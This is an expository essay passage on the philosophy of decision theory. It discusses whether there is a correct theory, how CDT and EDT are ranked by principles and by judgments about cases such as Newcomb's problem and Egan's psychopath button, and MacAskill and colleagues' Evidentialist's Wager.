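Step 4 is a little too strong, because an answer can follow from definitions and still be hard to find. The results about modal UDT, for instance, needed proofs. Step 3 is more doubtful, because someone facing Newcomb's boxes wants as much money as possible, and that purpose doesn't determine a single meaning of "better". An anti-realist will say that the question then has no answer, while a realist will say that it is the question decision theory is supposed to answer.

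Garfinkel takes from Parfit another reason to doubt that definitions can end the dispute. The devil offers a dying man a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize in return for a year of torture. The prize is a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The man cares only about pleasure and pain. In expectation, the trillion years of pleasure exactly balance the torture, so the lollipop makes the offer very slightly favourable. A theorist who maximises expected value says the man should accept, while a risk-averse theorist says he should refuse.

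If "should" means "maximises expected value", the first theorist has stated a tautology and the second an obvious falsehood. Yet they seem to disagree about something substantial. An anti-realist can reply that they only have different attitudes to risk. So the example shows that such a definition leaves out what they disagree about, but not that there is a correct answer.

### Could decision theory turn out like chemistry?

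One commenter on the blog post thinks decision theory resembles the study of materials before modern chemistry. Earlier approaches such as the classical elements, metalworking and alchemy were each useful for some tasks, and it might have seemed that none was best. Modern chemistry then proved far more accurate and useful than any of them. The commenter sees signs of similar progress in decision theory, from probability theory and Nash equilibrium to UDT, and expects more.

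Another commenter answers that this comparison works only if the aim is to build useful agents or make predictions. In much of the debate, such as the argument over whether EDT gives us reason to cooperate with beings elsewhere in the multiverse, people seem to be asking what is rational, not which model is useful. Another difference is that chemists could test their theories by predicting what would happen when they mixed two substances, whereas CDT and EDT don't make competing predictions about who will get the million.

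A further reply concerns the blogger's own example of models of computation. Computer scientists have worked out which models are equivalent and which are more powerful. A Turing machine can do everything a finite automaton can, and can also check whether the brackets match in a text of any length, which a finite automaton can't. The commenter expects decision theories to form a similar partial order, with some simply better than others for anyone able to implement them.

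The same critic asks what "simply better" means. Computer scientists have an agreed measure, the set of problems a model can solve. Theory dominance would be the nearest equivalent in decision theory, but it needs an agreed way to score each problem. Scoring by average winnings leaves CDT, EDT and FDT unranked.

In *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives*, Wei Dai, who invented UDT, describes one way anti-realism might turn out to be true. Perhaps no decision theory does better than every other in every situation, and there is no widely agreed way to say which one "wins" overall. A commenter on the post notes that Skalse's two boxes, which can be set against any theory, support the first premise. But the two premises aren't enough to show that no theory is better than another. Doctors may lack a treatment that is best for every patient, and may disagree about how to compare the treatments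 they have, but it doesn't follow that no treatment is better than another.

Some positions fall between realism and anti-realism. Bales argues in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018) that "rationally permissible" is indeterminate, and that EDT and CDT each correspond to one way of making it precise. The word "bald" is similarly indeterminate, since people can draw the line at different numbers of hairs without misusing it. On this view, leaving the umbrella at home is plainly irrational when both theories require taking it, but there may be no fact about whether taking both of Newcomb's boxes is permissible.

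A commenter on Garfinkel's post makes a related point about the word "north". In most places, it can mean the direction of the magnetic pole or of the Earth's axis without causing trouble. In Greenland, the two directions differ enough that a traveller has to say which she means, but she can keep using the word.

Garfinkel also thinks anti-realism undermines itself. If there are no facts about what we should believe, it can't be true that we should believe anti-realism. This objection applies only to the broadest version of anti-realism, since someone could accept that there are facts about what to believe but deny that there are facts about which box to take.

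### Ranking theories by principle

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) agree that performance can't settle which theory to follow, but they think we can still compare theories by the principles behind them. They consider several possible meanings of "winning", starting with avoiding dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated, in their sense, if the agent is certain that it is worse for her than some alternative.

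Suppose someone thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that dry weather is also 60% likely. She pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Any probabilities that add up to 100% would have prevented this loss, including 60% and 40% or 5% and 95%, so the argument rules out her beliefs but doesn't establish which ones she should have instead.

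A person can avoid sure losses without using exact probabilities. According to Clifton and DiGiovanni, arguments that appeal to sure losses show only that we can describe a person who avoids them *as if* she were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. For example, she might think that the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 70%, reject any plan that is worse than some other plan at every probability in that range, and choose among the remaining plans by a different rule, such as picking the one with the best worst case.

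An agent who recalculates at every step can still end up with a sure loss unless she also excludes plans that would have looked dominated from her earlier point of view. The principle is therefore more demanding than it first seems, but it still leaves her a wide choice.

It also doesn't settle whether to one-box or two-box, because one-boxing is certain to be worse only if we hold the contents of the opaque box fixed. Another reader argued that a choice can look dominated in a payoff table and still win, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

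Clifton and DiGiovanni find similar gaps in the other meanings of "winning":

- **Good results in the long run.** Some learning methods provably approach the best possible performance after enough attempts. But someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe can't observe directly whether her efforts worked, and she may not get a second attempt.
- **Success so far.** Gut feelings are a decent guide to other people's characters and a poor guide to the stock market. To rely on a method's record, we need reason to think that whatever made it work before is still at work. If we justify that belief by the record of our past beliefs, we start a regress.
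- **Giving the answers we already favour.** Someone may feel that refusing to pay in XOR blackmail is "winning". But if consequences are what make an act right, Clifton and DiGiovanni don't see how the act itself can be the test of a theory.

They conclude that we also need "non-pragmatic" principles, which we accept because they seem right in themselves and not because following them leads to good results. Their examples include giving equal weight to outcomes when our information doesn't favor any of them, preferring simpler hypotheses, and deferring to people who know more. In a comment, DiGiovanni explains that the reason for accepting a principle matters. If someone defers to experts because this has tended to work out well, she is really following the principle of doing what has worked before.

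Most of these examples concern what to believe, so they don't rank CDT and EDT. Ranking them requires principles about choice, such as MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs, which defenders of UDT reject, or the principle that an agent should ignore whatever her act can't affect, which defenders of EDT reject. Clifton and DiGiovanni say that people can reflect on which principles they find most compelling, as they do in ethics, and favour suspending judgement where the principles leave a question open. They don't claim that principles must be true independently of what anybody thinks. Each person can rank the theories this way, but people who find different principles compelling may rank them differently.

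Several readers thought the essay was attacking a view nobody holds. One said he didn't know of anyone, in academic decision theory or on LessWrong, who believes that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to determine what people should do, and complained that the essay cited no one who did. Clifton replied that they had made the weaker claim that people often use dominated strategies to argue for norms of rationality, and agreed that citations would have helped. The complaint has some force against the discussion of dominated strategies, but less against the essay as a whole, since Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for FDT by saying that its followers get more utility.

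Another objection was that "winning" is a loose enough word to cover taking advice and fitting the evidence, so no further principles are needed. DiGiovanni and Clifton regard that looseness as the problem, because a word that covers every good way of reasoning can't be used to find out which ways are good.

### Judgments about cases as evidence

Many philosophers proceed as if there were a fact about which theory is correct and our judgments were evidence of it. The usual method is reflective equilibrium. As Tersman's *Fresh Air?* describes it for ethics, we look for the theory that best fits our considered judgments. If it still conflicts with some of them, we modify the theory or discard those judgments.

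No familiar theory fits most people's judgments about all the cases. The smoking lesion counts against EDT for most people, and the philosopher Andy Egan devised cases that count against CDT. In the best-known one, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he cares more about staying alive. He is fairly sure he isn't a psychopath, but he also thinks only a psychopath would be likely to press the button.

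Suppose he values a world without psychopaths at 10, dying at −100, and leaving things as they are at 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, and a 95% chance conditional on pressing. By Lewis's formula, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, so he should press. By EDT's formula, it is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5, so he shouldn't. Most people agree with EDT here. *Egan and Agents*, which defends EDT, calls the conflict between the two sets of cases Egan's dilemma.

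A defender of CDT can modify the theory. In Skyrms and Joyce's version, the button stops looking attractive to the man as he becomes more inclined to press it. She can instead discard the judgment, perhaps because the case is too strange for anyone to judge reliably, as Neal thinks many imaginary cases are. Or she can try to explain a judgment away, for instance by attributing the hitchhiker's willingness to pay to gratitude.

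When no such move is available, people have to weigh the judgments by how confident they are in each. Suppose two people both give a weight of 3 to smoking in the lesion case and 4 to not pressing the button. One gives 5 to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, while the other gives 5 to taking both. Each chooses the theory that requires giving up the least weight.

| | Weight given up by accepting EDT | Weight given up by accepting CDT |
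|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 9 |
| Second person | 8 | 4 |

The first person accepts EDT and the second accepts CDT. They used the same method and agreed about two of the three cases, but they disagreed about Newcomb's problem at the start and still disagreed after applying the method. Considering more cases might lead them to accept the same theory, but only if they agreed about enough of the new ones.

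*How to not do decision theory backwards* makes a more basic criticism. The judgment that an agent should refuse to pay a blackmailer is not itself a reason to refuse, so it can't directly justify a theory that recommends refusing. Reflective equilibrium has the same problem, because it lets us discard some judgments but still treats the rest as justification. The essay does allow that a strong feeling that you should do something may be evidence that you would find good reasons for it if you thought longer.

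In XOR blackmail, the obvious reason to refuse to pay is that paying has no effect on the termites. A defender of EDT already knows this and denies that it is decisive. Stating the reason therefore makes the argument clearer but doesn't bring the dispute any closer to a resolution, because the two sides now disagree about the principle instead of the case.

Reflective equilibrium doesn't imply anti-realism merely because our judgments directly justify theories and people's judgments differ, although a comment on the essay says it seems to. Two detectives with different evidence may each be justified in suspecting a different person, even though only one person committed the crime. Anti-realism would follow only if a theory were correct *because* it fits someone's judgments.

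But the detectives' evidence is connected to the crime in some way, and it's harder to say what connects our judgments to facts about rationality. Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to realism, thinks this is the most serious objection to it. He cites the philosopher Sharon Street, who argues that natural selection shaped our judgments about what we should do without selecting them for accuracy, so it would be surprising if they were accurate. A realist might answer that selection favoured judgments that helped people get what they needed. This answers the objection only if rational acts are the ones that leave people better off, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which acts those are.

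### Betting on a theory you doubt

Someone who believes there is a correct theory may still be unsure which it is. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) that an altruistic person in this position should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she is much more confident in CDT.

MacAskill and colleagues' argument assumes that someone unsure which decision theory is right should hedge, giving more weight to a theory when more is at stake according to it. To support this, they describe a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty. CDT then ranks taking one box and taking both equally, while EDT strongly favours taking one. Even someone who is 90% confident in CDT seems to have good reason to take one box, since she loses nothing according to CDT. They also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were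 higher for EDT than for CDT.

In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The opaque box holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Each dose saves a life. By EDT's formula, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. By CDT's formula, taking both is better by exactly one life.

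If the agent weights these differences by her confidence in each theory, she should take one box if she is more than about 10% confident in EDT. If she is only 1% confident in EDT, it contributes 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in favour of one box, and CDT contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of both, so she should take both.

But she may not be the only person who faces such a choice. The universe is very large, and a great many people may live in the future, some of whom reason much as she does. Her taking one box is evidence that they will too. Suppose it raises the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point. Each then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT, but nothing under CDT, because her choice has no effect on them.

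| Similar agents elsewhere | EDT's weight for one box (1% confidence) | CDT's weight for both (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0.99 |
| 1,025 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 8.9 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 880 | 0.99 |

If there are more than 1,025 such agents, she should take one box. The argument works only if she is altruistic, since a selfish person wouldn't care how many doses strangers find. It also applies to FDT, which likewise takes account of similar agents whom her choice can't affect.

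### Comparing the stakes

The table treats a life at stake according to EDT as equal to a life at stake according to CDT. Moral theories are notoriously difficult to compare in this way. Someone torn between a theory that requires killing one person to save five and a theory that forbids it can't work out from either theory how bad the forbidden killing is on the other's scale. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for EDT and CDT. The two theories differ about which probabilities to use but not about how good the outcomes are, so both can use the agent's own values.

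They consider the objection that this unfairly favours EDT. A similar complaint arises in ethics about comparing total welfare with average welfare. If we make the two scales match for a population of one, then giving everybody in a population of a billion one more unit of welfare counts a billion times as much on the total scale as on the average scale. Anyone who hedges between the two theories will then nearly always follow the one that maximises the total.

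MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale sometimes makes the stakes lower for EDT. Suppose that the transparent box holds $10,000 for charity and the opaque box may hold $20,000. The agent has an evil twin who always chooses as she does, faces prizes half as large, and gives his winnings to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as hers does good. Without the twin, she would have $9,600 at stake according to EDT. The twin's choice cancels half of that, leaving $4,800, while CDT's figure is still $10,000. So the scale doesn't guarantee that EDT wins, but they expect such cases to be rare in practice.

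Critics have questioned that expectation, because if intelligent beings can have almost any values, an agent might have as many evil twins as good ones. The evidence her choice gives her about the evil twins' successes would then offset the evidence it gives her about the good twins' successes, and the stakes for EDT would fall back to 8.8 lives. MacAskill and colleagues answer that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. But the critics point out that she doesn't know which kind of twin is more numerous. If she expects the numbers to be equal, the chance that they are not gives her no reason to take one box.

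With a million similar agents, the wager succeeds if she expects slightly more than 50.05% of them to share her values. She has some reason to expect this, since she knows of one agent, herself, who has both her values and her way of reasoning. But if she expected the figure to be 49.9%, EDT itself would recommend taking both boxes. What she should do about the doses would then depend on a very precise guess about strangers' values.

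An infinite universe makes the wager more extreme. If infinitely many similar agents exist, infinitely many doses save lives whichever box she takes, so adding up the lives saved no longer distinguishes the two choices. One proposal is to compare the choices' expected value within larger and larger regions around her. As long as good twins outnumber evil ones in every sufficiently large region, the stakes for EDT grow without limit while those for CDT don't, so *any* confidence in EDT above zero is enough to favor the choice it recommends. Awkwardly, the proposal also implies that moving the same people to different places can change which choice is better, even if everyone is just as well off as before.

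A defender of CDT may take this as a reason not to hedge. She could adopt My Favourite Theory, the view that she should follow whichever theory she finds most likely and ignore the rest. If she is unsure whether to do that or to hedge, she needs another rule for weighing those two options, and she may be unsure about that rule as well. MacAskill and colleagues consider this regress a major challenge and don't claim to solve it. They leave open whether anyone ought to hedge, and argue only that altruistic people who hedge should generally act as EDT recommends.
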